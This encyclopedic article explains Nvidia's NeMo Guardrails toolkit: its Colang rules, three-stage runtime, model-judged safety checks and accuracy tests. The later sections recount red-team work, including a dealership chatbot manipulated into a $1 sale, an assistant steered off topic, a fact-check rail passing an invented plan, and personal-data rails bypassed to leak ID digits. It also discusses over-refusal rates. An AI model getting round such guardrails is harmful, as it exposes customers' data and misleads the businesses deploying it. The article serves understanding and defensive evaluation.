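# NeMo Guardrails: Nvidia's open-source toolkit for programmable safety rails on language models

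## Why companies wanted guardrails for chatbots

NeMo Guardrails is an open-source Python library for controlling the inputs, actions and outputs of applications built on large language models. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict what text should come next. Nvidia, the American chip company, released NeMo Guardrails in April 2023 and still maintains it. According to Nvidia's current documentation, developers add the library to chatbots and similar applications to block, alter or validate messages and answers that are unsafe, off-topic, malicious or against policy.

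The library sits between the application and the model. A bank's website, for example, passes a customer's message to the library, which checks it and forwards it to the model if it passes. The library then checks the model's answer before returning it to the website. Nvidia's *Architecture Overview* describes the library as an intermediary. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023), the paper in which Nvidia's researchers set out the design, uses the networking term "proxy". Each rule or check is called a guardrail, or rail for short. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024), a position paper from outside the company, defines a guardrail more formally as an algorithm that takes the model's input, its output or both, and determines whether and how to intervene to reduce the risk.

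### General-purpose models in customer service

On 1 March 2023 OpenAI began selling other businesses access to the model behind ChatGPT through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* gave the price as $0.002 per 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), a tenth of what the company's earlier GPT-3.5 models cost. Snap, Instacart, Shopify and the online learning company Quizlet were among the first customers. They got the same model that the public was using, which answered questions about groceries, tax law or poetry equally readily. Kahn (2023), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for business customers*, noted that ChatGPT was prone to inventing information. Quizlet's chief executive told him that the company restricted its chatbot tutor's answers to study material already on Quizlet.

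Banks were further along with chatbots than most industries. *Chatbots in consumer finance*, a June 2023 report from the US regulator the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, found that all ten of the largest US commercial banks had one and that about 37% of the US population had used a bank's chatbot in 2022. Much of the industry still relied on simple rule-based bots, but some firms were moving to language models. Morgan Stanley was testing a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 to supply scripts to its financial advisers.

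A company that made this move ran into four kinds of failure, and a bank's assistant can illustrate all of them.

The mildest problem is an off-topic answer. For example, a customer might ask a bank's assistant which party to vote for, and it might reply with an opinion. The answer may be harmless, but it appears under the bank's name and the bank pays for the tokens. In *Right on Track*, Nvidia's announcement of the library, Cohen gave the tamer example of a customer-service assistant answering questions about the weather.

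Invented facts, known as hallucinations, are a more serious problem. For example, if a customer asks whether a bank refunds overdraft fees, a model without access to the bank's policy might invent a 60-day refund window. The CFPB attributed the problem to the models' underlying statistical methods, which are poorly suited to telling correct data from incorrect. It also warned that a bank may break the law if it gives inaccurate information where the law requires accuracy. Older bots had a crude safeguard. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Gets Mixed Customer Service Reviews From Retailers and Brands* reported in January 2023 that they were designed to say "I don't know" when they could not handle a request, whereas ChatGPT was more likely to answer with full confidence, right or wrong.

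In November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after buying his ticket, but the airline's own policy page ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told him. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a Canadian small-claims tribunal, rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02. Air Canada never disclosed what kind of chatbot it was running, so the case is evidence about liability, not about how often language models make things up. The problem has continued in chatbots since 2023, though. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) still describes them filling gaps with invented answers that sound like policy.

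Most public discussion of AI safety focuses on harmful content. At the bank, a customer might ask how to disguise the source of a large cash deposit and get usable advice on money laundering. The category is broad in practice. For example, the safety check in *Banking Done Right* (2025), a paper about a retail-banking assistant, covers violence, fraud, sexual crimes, defamation, requests for confidential personal data, and political controversy, among other things.

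Users can also cause failures on purpose. A jailbreak is a message written to make a model give answers it has been trained or told to refuse. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's, and it can arrive in a chat message or in a document the model reads. In December 2023, a user manipulated the chatbot of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, into accepting $1 for a $70,000 Chevy Tahoe, as PYMNTS's *In the GenAI Era, Why Are Customer Service Chatbots Dumb?* recounts. The dealership refused to honour the deal and took the chatbot down.

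### Training the model, or instructing it

Before Nvidia offered a third option, companies had two ways to restrict chatbots. One was to train restrictions into the model. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the highly rated ones. Rebedea and colleagues call restrictions trained into a model "embedded rails".

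Embedded rails come with the model and need no work from the company that uses it, but they are general. A model maker will train its model to refuse to help with fraud, but not to refuse questions about a rival bank's mortgages. Adding a restriction takes a large set of human ratings, and the restriction is hard to change once the model is running. Some developers have replaced the human raters with a language model, which saves labour but leaves the restriction just as hard to change. Dong and colleagues add that retraining is often too expensive, and that it is not possible with closed models. A bank that rents a model through an API cannot access the numerical weights it would need to change.

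The other remedy was for developers to write the rules in a system prompt, a block of instructions that precedes the customer's messages and that the model is supposed to obey over anything the customer types. An employee can write one in an afternoon and change it the next day. However, *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (Mu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) explains that models learn this order of precedence from examples rather than having it programmed in. It can therefore fail by accident as well as under attack.

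Mu and colleagues demonstrated the accidental kind by taking the system prompt of a real text-adventure game and adding between 1 and 20 if-then rules, each requiring a particular piece of text under a particular condition. They then sent messages that triggered the rules and had a program check the replies. The test involved no attacker, long conversation or conflicting instructions. All five models did reasonably well with a few rules, but their success rates fell towards zero as the number rose. OpenAI's o3-mini, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem before answering, did substantially better than the same company's GPT-4o. Real system prompts in the researchers' collection contained 5.1 rules on average, so the results at 20 rules overstate the usual problem, and newer models have since replaced all of those tested.

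A second experiment is closer to the bank's situation. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) set up 21 assistants, including one for a bank, each with a system prompt stating what it should and should not handle. They sent the assistants on-topic questions, plainly off-topic questions taken from a set of exam questions, and off-topic questions disguised as on-topic ones. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.3 accepted 99.6% of the on-topic questions and refused 69.7% of the plainly off-topic ones, but it refused only 4.2% of the disguised ones.

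The strongest commercial models of the time did far better. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro refused over 99% of both the plain and the disguised off-topic questions, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 refused about 95% of both. OpenAI's GPT-5 refused 98.4% of the plain ones but only 63.4% of the disguised ones. By late 2025, a good system prompt could keep some of the best models on topic in a test like this one, but a company running a smaller or cheaper model could not count on that. The test also doesn't settle how well models stay on topic over a long exchange. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) cites research in which models fail to follow system prompts consistently, particularly over several turns and with complex instructions.

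Nvidia's alternative was the programmable rail, a rule that the application's developer writes and that can run alongside any language model. The bank can read the rule, change it without retraining anything, and keep it when it switches to another supplier. Software outside the model decides when the check runs, so the check does not depend on the model keeping track of a long list of instructions. However, many of the toolkit's rails ask a language model for a judgement, which can be wrong. Rebedea and colleagues concede that the approach is "not a perfect solution" and advise developers to use programmable rails together with embedded ones, especially for safety.

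### Intents, scripts and what Nvidia kept of them

The idea of steering a conversation from outside was older than language models. Companies had for years built chatbots with tools such as the open-source Rasa, Google's Dialogflow and Microsoft's LUIS. These systems work in two steps. A language-understanding component first matches the customer's message to one of a fixed list of intents and extracts the details, called slots. "Move 200 dollars to my savings account" becomes the intent *transfer money*, with the slots *amount: 200* and *destination: savings*. A dialogue manager then selects the next step based on the conversation so far, such as asking for the destination if it is missing. The replies come from a fixed set that a designer wrote in advance.

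A bot of this sort cannot invent a refund policy, because a designer has already reviewed every sentence it can produce. It is predictable, and a bank's lawyers can read the whole script. But it is also rigid and laborious to maintain, since the designer has to foresee everything customers might want and keep the list current as products change. Even a research dataset of banking messages that Nvidia used to test its toolkit contains 77 intents.

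Customers whose problem is not on the list get no help. The CFPB compared the experience to using a command line, where people must know the correct phrase to get what they want. It also reported complaints about "doom loops", in which the bot repeats unhelpful answers and offers no way to reach a human. One customer with a credit card payment due that day wrote that they were going in circles with a virtual assistant and expected a late fee as a result. These complaints cannot establish how common the problem is, but they show why a bank with a predictable chatbot might still want a language model.

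Nvidia tried to let developers script conversations without listing every case in advance. In a technical post for the release, Nvidia likened working with the toolkit to working with a traditional dialogue manager. The developer uses a language called Colang to specify how conversations should go, and the language model handles the wording and the cases nobody foresaw. Matching free text to the developer's rules takes some standard machine-learning techniques.

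An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a piece of text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. "My card has gone missing" and "I can't find my Visa" share almost no words, but their embeddings are close together. Nearest-neighbour search finds the stored embeddings closest to that of a new message, so the software can look up the developer's examples that most resemble what the customer typed.

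Few-shot prompting puts a few worked examples in the prompt so that the model continues the pattern, with no retraining. In retrieval-augmented generation, the software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt. The model can then answer from the bank's actual fee schedule, although it may still misread the passage or add details that aren't in it.

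### Two ways for a rail to be wrong

A rail that blocks messages can let a harmful one through or stop a harmless one. The detection rate is the share of harmful messages that the rail blocks, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it blocks. A rail can easily achieve a detection rate of 100% by blocking everything, or a false positive rate of zero by blocking nothing.

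Real systems come close to these extremes. In tests by Lei and colleagues, a 24-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral refused 99.9% of the plain off-topic questions but also refused about 27% of the proper ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, accepted 99.9% of the proper questions but refused only 7.9% of the plain off-topic ones. The researchers combined the acceptance rate *A* for proper questions and the average refusal rate *R* for off-topic ones into a harmonic mean, 2*AR*/(*A* + *R*), which stays low if either rate is low. Mistral's model scored 80.0 and Haiku 60.1.

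Rebedea and colleagues reported that with GPT-3.5 Turbo and checks on both input and output, their toolkit blocked close to 99% of harmful requests and 2% of helpful ones. They tested equal numbers of each, but a bank's customers send far fewer harmful messages than harmless ones. Suppose the bank's assistant receives 10,000 messages a day, of which 100 are harmful. At those rates, the rails would block about 99 of the harmful messages and 198 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so two out of every three blocked messages would come from customers with an ordinary question.

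## April 2023: the first release and how Colang steers a conversation

Nvidia released the first version of NeMo Guardrails on 25 April 2023 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code, including in products for sale. In a TechCrunch report reprinted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Releases a Toolkit To Make Text-Generating AI 'Safer'*, Jonathan Cohen, Nvidia's vice president of applied research, said the company had worked on the underlying system for "many years". He said Nvidia had realised only about a year before the release that the system suited models like ChatGPT.

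Nvidia had commercial reasons to give the software away. The toolkit was also part of NeMo, the company's framework for building language models, and TechCrunch's reporter thought Nvidia would surely prefer customers to pay for the hosted version. Kahn (2023), in *Executives know the generative A.I. boom is a big deal*, pointed to chip sales, since companies that are afraid to run chatbots don't buy processors for them. The consultancy KPMG had just surveyed 225 executives at large US companies, and 90% reported moderate to highly significant concerns about the risks of generative AI. The toolkit did not need Nvidia's hardware, though. According to AIwire's *Nvidia’s AI Safety Tool Protects Against Bot Hallucinations*, the part that interprets developers' rules runs on ordinary processors.

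### Three advertised purposes

Nvidia advertised three kinds of guardrail. Topical guardrails keep a chatbot to its subject. Safety guardrails are meant to make its answers accurate and appropriate, for example by checking facts or filtering out abusive language. Security guardrails limit which outside programs the chatbot can connect to. In one of Nvidia's examples, an assistant answers employees' questions about human resources. According to CNBC's launch story, the guardrails kept this assistant from discussing the company's financial performance or looking up private data about other employees.

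These labels describe a rail's purpose, and people applied them differently to jailbreaks. Nvidia's technical post listed attempts to hack a chatbot into giving inappropriate answers under safety, while SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia open-sources software to add guardrails to AI chatbots* (2023) put jailbreaks under security.

The rails also differ in how much judgement they require. Cohen described a security rail as an "allow list" of approved interfaces, so ordinary code can check a name against the list. Topical rails require interpreting free text, because nobody can list every way of bringing up politics. Most safety rails do too, and in 2023 they mainly worked by asking a language model whether a message or an answer was acceptable.

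Cohen told CNBC that a developer could write a script that made the chatbot respond in a set way to a given topic "no matter what". The developer would not have to trust a language model to follow instructions, he said, because the response was "hard coded in the execution logic". He told SiliconANGLE that language models are difficult to use if you are afraid of what they might say, and that "the guardrails system solves that problem".

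At the press briefing he was more cautious. Fierce Sensors' *Nvidia sets up Guardrails to keep Generative AI on track* quotes him as saying "we don't think that we've solved any one of these problems". He explained that Nvidia aimed to collect the best current methods in one place and add better ones as researchers found them. He also expected the toolkit to be useful if regulators or the industry agreed on safety standards. Cyprus Mail's *Nvidia releases software tools to help chatbots watch their language* (2023) reports him saying that standards are hard to discuss without a way to implement them. TechCrunch noted that Nvidia acknowledged the toolkit would not catch everything, and Cohen added that developers might write rules that were too broad or too narrow.

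The main advantage Nvidia claimed over a system prompt was that the rails are "hard coded", which is true for only part of the process.

### Writing a rule in Colang

Developers write their rules in Colang, a language that mixes English phrases with the layout of Python. The toolkit's first releases, versions 0.1 to 0.7, used Colang 1.0, and Nvidia began introducing a second version in 2024. Nvidia invented the language because, according to its *Colang 1.0 Language Syntax*, older ways of planning a dialogue, such as flow charts, do not suit the flexible conversations people have with language models.

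A Colang 1.0 script has three main kinds of block. The following script for a bank's assistant uses all of them:

```
define user ask about politics
  "Which party should I vote for?"
  "Is the president doing a good job?"
  "Who do you think will win the election?"

define user ask about overdraft fee
  "What do you charge for an overdraft?"
  "How much does it cost if I go below zero?"

define bot decline politics
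  "I can't discuss politics, but I can help with your accounts and cards."

define flow politics
  user ask about politics
  bot decline politics

define flow overdraft fee
  user ask about overdraft fee
  bot explain overdraft fee
```

The phrase "ask about politics" is a canonical form, a short standard label for what a message means. The quoted sentences beneath it are examples of messages with that meaning. The "define bot" block defines a canonical form for the assistant's message, but its quoted sentence is the exact text the customer will see. If the developer supplies several sentences, the software picks one at random. A flow then puts the forms in order, so that the assistant declines when the customer asks about politics. The script contains no text for "explain overdraft fee", so the language model writes that answer.

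Canonical forms resemble the intents of older chatbots, and Nvidia tells developers they can think of them that way. The difference is that the language model writes the form, using the developer's list as a guide, and can write a new one if nothing on the list fits.

Flows can also cover several turns. A bank might want its assistant to offer to block a lost card, and to do so only if the customer agrees:

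```
define flow lost card
  user report lost card
  bot offer to block card

  when user accept offer
    $blocked = execute block_card
    bot report result of block
  else when user decline offer
    bot explain how to block card later
```

The word "execute" runs an action, a piece of Python code that the bank's programmers have written separately. Because scripts can run code, Nvidia warns developers to inspect Colang files from untrusted sources before loading them.

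### From message to reply

The runtime, the part of the library that carries out the script, handles each message in three stages, working through a chain of events. The customer's message is the first event. The runtime responds by producing a canonical form, which is another event and leads to a next step, and so on until there is nothing left to do.

Suppose a customer of the bank types, "Are you for the Democrats or the Republicans?"

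In the first stage, the runtime assigns this message a canonical form. It searches the embeddings of the script's example sentences for the five closest to the message. The script above has only five, so the search returns all of them, but a real assistant might have hundreds. According to Nvidia's *Colang Architecture Guide*, the runtime then sends the language model a prompt with general instructions, followed by a sample conversation in Colang notation, the five examples with their canonical forms, and the current conversation up to the customer's message. The model continues the pattern by writing the next line, which in this case should be "ask about politics".

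For this stage, the runtime sets the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choice, to zero, so the same message should usually get the same form. The prompt includes the current conversation, which matters for flows like the one for lost cards, since "yes please" only means "accept offer" if the assistant has just offered something.

In the second stage, the runtime decides what happens next. The form matches the first line of the politics flow, so the runtime takes the next line, "bot decline politics", from the script without calling the model.

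In the third stage, the runtime finds that the developer has written a sentence for "decline politics" and returns it word for word. The language model has identified the message's topic, but the runtime has never prompted it for an opinion on the two parties. Nvidia's *Core Colang Concepts* traces a greeting along the same path, using OpenAI's small GPT-4o mini model. The exchange took one model call, 0.48 seconds and 524 tokens.

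Now suppose the customer asks, "Will my card work in Japan?" None of the examples is close in meaning, so the model might write a new form, "ask about using card abroad". That form appears nowhere in the script, so no flow begins with it. The runtime then finds the five most relevant flows and puts them in a second prompt, from which the model generates the next step. With the overdraft flow as a pattern, the model might write "bot explain using card abroad". The developer has supplied no text for that either, so the runtime makes a third call to have the model write the reply. If the bank has connected a collection of documents, the runtime first retrieves relevant passages and adds them to this last prompt.

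Nvidia's example of an unmatched message was "What is the capital of France?", sent to an assistant whose only flow was a greeting. The model wrote the form "ask general question", which the developer had not defined, though it appeared in the prompt's sample conversation. The model then chose "bot response for general question" as the next step and replied that the capital was Paris. This took three calls to the model, 1.79 seconds and 1,374 tokens.

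By default, the model chooses the next step only when none of the developer's flows specifies one. The instruction to ask the model is itself a flow in the library, with a priority of 0.9, while a developer's flows have a default priority of 1.

The question about France also shows that the assistant answers by default. A rule against politics blocks only politics, so a bank that wants its assistant to discuss only banking has to write rules for other subjects too, or put the restriction in the general instructions and rely on the model to obey them, as it would with a system prompt.

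### A fixed rule that depends on a model's judgement

Cohen was right about what happens after the customer's message is converted to the form "ask about politics". Ordinary software then selects the next step and returns a sentence that the bank's lawyers could have approved and that the customer's phrasing can't change.

But a language model produces the form by following a prompt, so although the rule is fixed, the decision about whether it applies is a prediction that can be wrong. A topical rail is therefore only as reliable as that prediction. Cohen hinted at this in TechCrunch's report, noting that the toolkit worked best with models that were "sufficiently good at instruction-following", which ruled out some of the open-source models available at the time.

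The prediction can fail because the model mislabels the topic. A customer might ask, "Would the opposition's savings tax leave me better off?" If the model writes "ask about savings tax", the politics flow never starts, and the model chooses its own next step and writes its own answer. The model can also make the opposite error. A customer who wants to set up a monthly donation to a political party has an ordinary banking question, but if the model labels it "ask about politics", the customer gets the same fixed refusal as someone who did ask about politics.

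The model can also describe a message correctly but fail to trigger the rule because its wording differs from the script's. For example, it might write "ask about election" for a question about an election when the script uses another phrase. To handle this, the software compares embeddings and uses the most similar form in the script if the similarity exceeds a threshold. Developers have to choose the threshold, and if it is too low, some harmless messages will trigger the wrong flow.

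If the developer names a bot message without writing any text for it, the last stage also depends on the model, which has to write the refusal from the phrase "decline politics" alone. Rebedea and colleagues use a temperature of 0.7 or 1 for this stage, so the wording will vary from one customer to the next. A bank that wants the full benefit of a hard-coded response has to write the text itself.

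A topical rail probably has to use a model somewhere, because a list of forbidden words would have to anticipate every party, politician and policy, and it would flag customers who work for one of them. In TechTarget's *Nvidia NeMo Guardrails addresses trust concerns with AI bots*, the analyst Karl Freund defended using a language model to constrain a language model, saying, "You're not going to solve this problem by writing C code."

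Colang gives the model a narrower task than a system prompt does. The model only has to name a topic, and its prompt includes five relevant examples. The library also records the canonical form it assigned to each message, so the developer can inspect the result. If the assistant answers a political question, the developer can see from the record whether the model named the wrong topic and, if so, add that question to the examples.

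### How often the model chose correctly

Nvidia's researchers tested this decision in June 2023 on two public sets of short messages that others had collected to train older chatbots. The banking set covers 77 intents, such as a late card or a declined payment, and the chit-chat set covers 76. The researchers turned each intent into a canonical form and wrote a simple flow for it. They held back up to three messages per intent for testing, 231 from the banking set and 226 from the chit-chat set, and used the rest as stored examples.

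Rebedea and colleagues counted how often the model wrote the right canonical form and how often the runtime produced the right next step. They also varied the number of stored examples, since a developer writing a script by hand might supply only one or two for each form. These are their published banking results, with scores in brackets for when the software also accepted forms with a similar meaning.

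| Model | Stored examples per intent | Right canonical form | Right next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI) | all | 77% (82%) | 83% (84%) |
| text-davinci-003 | 3 | 65% | 73% |
| text-davinci-003 | 1 | 50% | 63% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo (OpenAI) | all | 38% (73%) | 45% (73%) |
| llama2-13b-chat (Meta) | all | 76% | 78% |
| falcon-7b-instruct | all | 70% (76%) | 75% (78%) |
| dolly-v2-3b | all | 32% (62%) | 40% (64%) |

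With every example available, text-davinci-003 led to the right next step for 83% of the 231 messages. With one example per intent, the figure fell to 63%. Because the test is small, each score has a margin of error of around five or six percentage points, but the drop is far larger than that. Rebedea and colleagues advise developers to store at least three examples for each intent.

The next step was right more often than the form, even though the second stage depends on the first. This is probably because a wrongly worded form often matches no flow. The runtime then shows the model the most relevant flows and asks it for a next step, which gives the model a second chance to find the right one.

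The result for gpt-3.5-turbo is the most awkward for Nvidia, because many businesses had just begun to use that model. Only 38% of its canonical forms matched exactly. The figure rose to 73% when similar wording counted, which suggests that many of the mismatched forms had the right meaning but different wording. Rebedea and colleagues observed that it produced a wider variety of forms than the other models, even with examples in the prompt. On chit-chat, accepting similar wording raised the score for forms from 44% to only 56%, compared with 89% for text-davinci-003.

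These figures do not translate into a detection rate or a false positive rate for a rail against politics. The researchers had written a flow for the intent behind every test message, so the tests did not show how the runtime handles a message that fits none of the intents. Telling 77 kinds of banking question apart is also harder than telling politics from banking, and confusing two questions about cards matters less than missing a forbidden topic. But nobody in the test was trying to disguise a question, and a user who does so can choose words that steer the model towards a different intent.

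The models in the table are also out of date. Nvidia's *Evaluate NeMo Guardrails Library Performance*, part of the current documentation, still reports the 2023 results, with the last additions made in March 2024. In that round, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote exactly the right form for 89% of the banking messages, and its text-bison model did so for 85%. Much stronger models have since replaced both, so the tests are a poor guide to the error rate a bank would see today. They are still useful for understanding the design, especially how much the result depended on the number of examples and on whether the model stuck to the developer's phrases.

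### Three calls where one would do

Rebedea and colleagues put the time and cost of the three stages at about three times those of an ordinary call to the model, and the longer prompts add a little more. Cohen had conceded to Kahn at the launch that some guardrails could make an application more expensive to run. This was an uncomfortable admission, because the executives in KPMG's survey had named cost as a main obstacle.

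The runtime has to make its three model calls one after the other, because each request after the first contains the answer to the previous one. It needs the canonical form before it can send the request for the next step, and it needs the next step before it can send the request for a reply. This rules out batching, a common way to save time by sending several requests to a model at once. In Nvidia's trace of the question about France, the three calls took 0.63, 0.64 and 0.53 seconds. The customer waited for all three, although only the last one produced any text for them to read.

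Going through all three calls triples the cost of a message. A political question that matches a flow with a prewritten refusal needs only the first call, so declining it costs roughly as much as answering it without the rails would have. Customers wait longest when they ask questions the developer did not script, and in a bank that could be most customers.

When the paper came out, the researchers were still studying whether one call could produce the form, the next step and the reply together. The library now has a setting for this. In Nvidia's tests on the banking messages, it made little difference to accuracy with text-davinci-003, which got 81% of next steps right with a single call and 83% with separate ones. With a related OpenAI model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the single call did better, at 83% against 74%. Shorter prompts also matched or beat the long ones on these messages. At least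 for simple exchanges, much of the extra cost came from Nvidia's first implementation rather than from canonical forms themselves.

With a different setting, the runtime skips the model in the first stage and uses the canonical form of the closest stored example, as Nvidia's *Guardrails Process* explains. This saves a model call, but the runtime can then no longer interpret the message in context or generate a new form.

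Rebedea and colleagues argued that some developers would accept the extra cost for more control, and that the cost would fall as computing got cheaper and small models improved. They pointed to the 7-billion-parameter falcon-7b-instruct, which came within eight points of text-davinci-003 on next steps in the banking test. Nvidia later addressed this cost more directly with an engine that leaves out the dialogue stages, for applications that only need messages and answers checked.

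### Objections from outside Nvidia

Dong and colleagues, who reviewed the toolkit and two other open-source guardrail systems in 2024, objected that its effectiveness is closely tied to nearest-neighbour search. The search they describe uses a small general-purpose embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2. If that model places a political question about savings tax close to the script's questions about savings accounts, the five examples in the prompt may include nothing about politics, making the language model less likely to write "ask about politics".

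Nvidia's tests partly support this objection. The language model did much worse when there were fewer good examples to retrieve, and a search that returns the wrong examples should have a similar effect. But the objection overstates the role of the search in the default setup, where the language model can disregard the retrieved examples. It applies fully to the setting that uses the closest example's form without calling the model.

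Dong and colleagues also complained that all three systems supplied only basic infrastructure, such as a language for rules and a sample workflow, without thorough studies of whether developers could build a satisfactory guardrail with it. Nvidia's researchers themselves described the toolkit's five example applications as demonstrations of how to build rails, "not as out-of-the-box safety features", and strongly recommended that developers adapt and strengthen them. A bank using the toolkit therefore has to decide which topics to cover, write the examples and test the result before it knows how well its rails perform.

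DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued in *OneShield* that Nvidia's reliance on predefined rules limits flexibility and requires continual updates, and that overly strict rules can make a chatbot's answers dull. Most of the team worked at IBM and were presenting IBM's competing guardrail system, so they had an interest in finding fault. They also repeated Dong and colleagues' point about nearest-neighbour search in almost the same words, so their version adds no new evidence for it.

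The complaint about updates is fair, since somebody at the bank may need to add examples of how customers ask about a new political controversy. Rebedea and colleagues had already answered the complaint about flexibility with the example of a travel assistant that has a flow for booking bus tickets. If a customer asks to book a flight, the model should be able to produce a similar flow for flights, even though the developer never wrote one.

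However, this flexibility also makes the system less reliable. When the model invents a flow for flights, no written rule governs what it does next, and the developer has to trust its judgement. A bank might accept that for a question about using a card in Japan, but not for one about whether a customer is entitled to a refund. Colang lets the bank script refund questions and leave card questions to the model, but the bank has to know in advance which questions need a script. Nvidia's accuracy tests don't show how well the model handles unscripted questions, since the researchers had written a flow for every intent in both sets.

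## May to October 2023: safety checks judged by a model, and their first tests

A topical rail needs a list of subjects, so it does little against a request for help with fraud that no script anticipated, or an answer about overdrafts that gets the fee wrong. NeMo Guardrails therefore came with four other checks. One checks the user's message, another checks the assistant's answer, a third compares the answer with a source text, and a fourth looks for invented facts when there is no source text.

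All four checks work by asking a general-purpose language model a yes-or-no question. Nvidia's documentation calls them self-checks, and in the simplest setup the model that answers the customer also does the checking. In May and June 2023 a security company published examples of the toolkit's rails failing. The figures Nvidia's researchers published in October looked much better, but the two sets of tests measured different things.

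### Four yes-or-no questions

The input check inserts the customer's message into a short prompt and has a model judge whether the message would make a language model break moderation policies and give answers it should not. If the model replies "yes", the library blocks the message. The output check inserts the assistant's answer into a prompt with the question "Is this output legal, ethical and not harmful to any person?", and the library blocks the answer if the model replies "no". Rebedea and colleagues set the temperature to zero for these checks too.

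Each check is a Python function that a Colang flow calls, so the 2023 paper groups all four under "execution rails". The flow also specifies what happens when a check flags a problem. In Nvidia's examples, the assistant withdraws its answer and tells the customer that the message breaks the moderation policy.

Neither question defines harm. The model applies whatever sense of "ethical" it learned in training, which saves the developer work but leaves the bank's lawyers with no written standard to review. Each check also receives only one piece of text. Suppose a customer asks whether a forged payslip would get past the bank's loan checks, and the assistant replies, "Yes, usually." The output check is given only those two words, which look harmless without the question.

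For the output check, the code that read the verdict searched the judging model's reply for the letters "no" and allowed the answer if it didn't find them, so an empty reply counted as approval. The current version treats an empty reply as unsafe. This matters more now than in 2023 because a reasoning model can use up its token allowance before it reaches a verdict.

Nvidia's current documentation page, *LLM Self-Check*, still includes the short questions almost unchanged, along with longer versions that spell out the rules. The longer input prompt lists ten grounds for blocking a message, including abusive language, computer code and requests for personal information. The longer output prompt gives the model the customer's message as well as the answer. Nvidia describes the longer prompts as more robust but slower, and tells developers to treat all the prompts, short and long, as a starting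 point.

The fact-checking rail is for assistants that answer from documents. It prompts the model to judge whether a source passage entails the assistant's answer, meaning that the answer must be true if the passage is. If the bank's fee schedule lists a $35 overdraft fee and the assistant says that the fee is $35 and refundable within 60 days, the passage does not support the second part and the model should reply "no". The prompt tells the model to use only the passage, so outdated answers based on an out-of-date fee schedule will pass the check.

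The hallucination rail is for questions with no source passage. It adapts a research method called SelfCheckGPT, which relies on the fact that a model's answers to a repeated question tend to agree if it has learned the fact and vary if it is making one up. The library has the model answer the same question *n* times at a temperature of 1, so the answers can differ. It joins *n* − 1 of them into one text and asks the model whether the remaining answer agrees with it. If a customer asks when the bank opened its first branch and the model answers 1962, 1987 and 2004, at least two are wrong.

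The method can't catch an error that the model repeats in every sampled answer. It is also expensive because it takes four calls to the model, three to sample answers and one to compare them. In Nvidia's example, the rail ran only on questions about people, a subject on which OpenAI's models tended to invent facts. The rail kept the answer and added a warning that it might be wrong.

### Robust Intelligence tests the first version

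Robust Intelligence, a San Francisco company that sold a rival product called AI Firewall, published *NeMo Guardrails Early Look* on 31 May 2023, five weeks after the toolkit came out. Its researchers tested version 0.1.0, beginning with an example assistant from Nvidia that used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to write its answers. The assistant was meant to answer questions about a US government jobs report and politely decline everything else.

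The rails generally stopped simple off-topic questions, but the researchers found it "relatively easy" to get the assistant to talk about Quebec's health ministry, President George W. Bush, the Franco-Prussian War and the plots of the *Back to the Future* films. Once it was off topic, they could lead it steadily further away. They called the result "unfettered access" to the model, which is a little overstated, because they also reported that the assistant would answer only factual questions once it was off topic.

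The assistant could also behave very differently after a restart, and by the end of one conversation it refused an appropriate question about the jobs report. The researchers could not tell whether the rails, the model or both were responsible. The three-stage runtime probably contributed, because it gives the model the conversation so far when the model labels a new message. Earlier off-topic messages can therefore affect the label.

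A second post by Robust Intelligence examined invented facts. The researchers made up a phone company with 50 plans and built an assistant to recommend them. When they supplied the plans as a table, the assistant ignored it and invented everything. They blamed the model's poor reading of tables, rewrote the plans as sentences and switched on the fact-checking rail. The assistant answered the first three questions almost perfectly. The rail then let through a recommendation for a "plan 55" with 30 gigabytes of data a month for 69.99. There was no plan 55, and none of the company's plans offered that much data or cost that much.

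Nvidia said this happened because the model had difficulty verifying many facts in a single query. If so, a developer could reduce the problem by giving the check only the few plans relevant to the question. The failure is still serious for a rail meant to catch invented products, and a bank with a long fee schedule could run into it without anyone attacking the system.

The third experiment tested the protection of private data. The researchers gave the assistant access to an invented table of employees, each with a nine-digit number standing in for a US social security number. Nvidia supplied no rail for personal data at the time, so the researchers wrote their own. The first version checked the assistant's answers for the name of the data field, the second checked for numbers in the right format, and the third used a language model to check whether an answer revealed any of the numbers.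 The researchers got past all three. The leaked digits were sometimes wrong, and in one case some belonged to a different employee, but the last version missed an answer that correctly gave the final four digits of an employee's number.

Robust Intelligence acknowledged that its researchers were new to the toolkit and that their personal-data rails might not be the best it could support. They also repeated Nvidia's warning that the supplied examples were demonstrations and needed strengthening before use. They did not report how many attempts they made, so readers cannot calculate a detection rate from their results. Both posts end by inviting readers to see a demonstration of AI Firewall, the company's competing product. The examples are specific enough to establish that these failures happened, but the company had little reason to look for the best configuration of Nvidia's toolkit.

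Press coverage left out most of these qualifications. The Financial Times' *Nvidia's AI software tricked into leaking data* (2023) reported that the researchers had made Nvidia's system release personal information from a database, without mentioning that they had invented the data and written the rails. It also called the product the "NeMo Framework", which is Nvidia's broader software for building language models, although the tests concerned NeMo Guardrails. The Decoder's *Researchers claim they hacked Nvidia's NeMo framework* repeated the name. A note by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, *AI Software Manipulated into Leaking Sensitive Data*, called it the "NVIDIA AI Platform".

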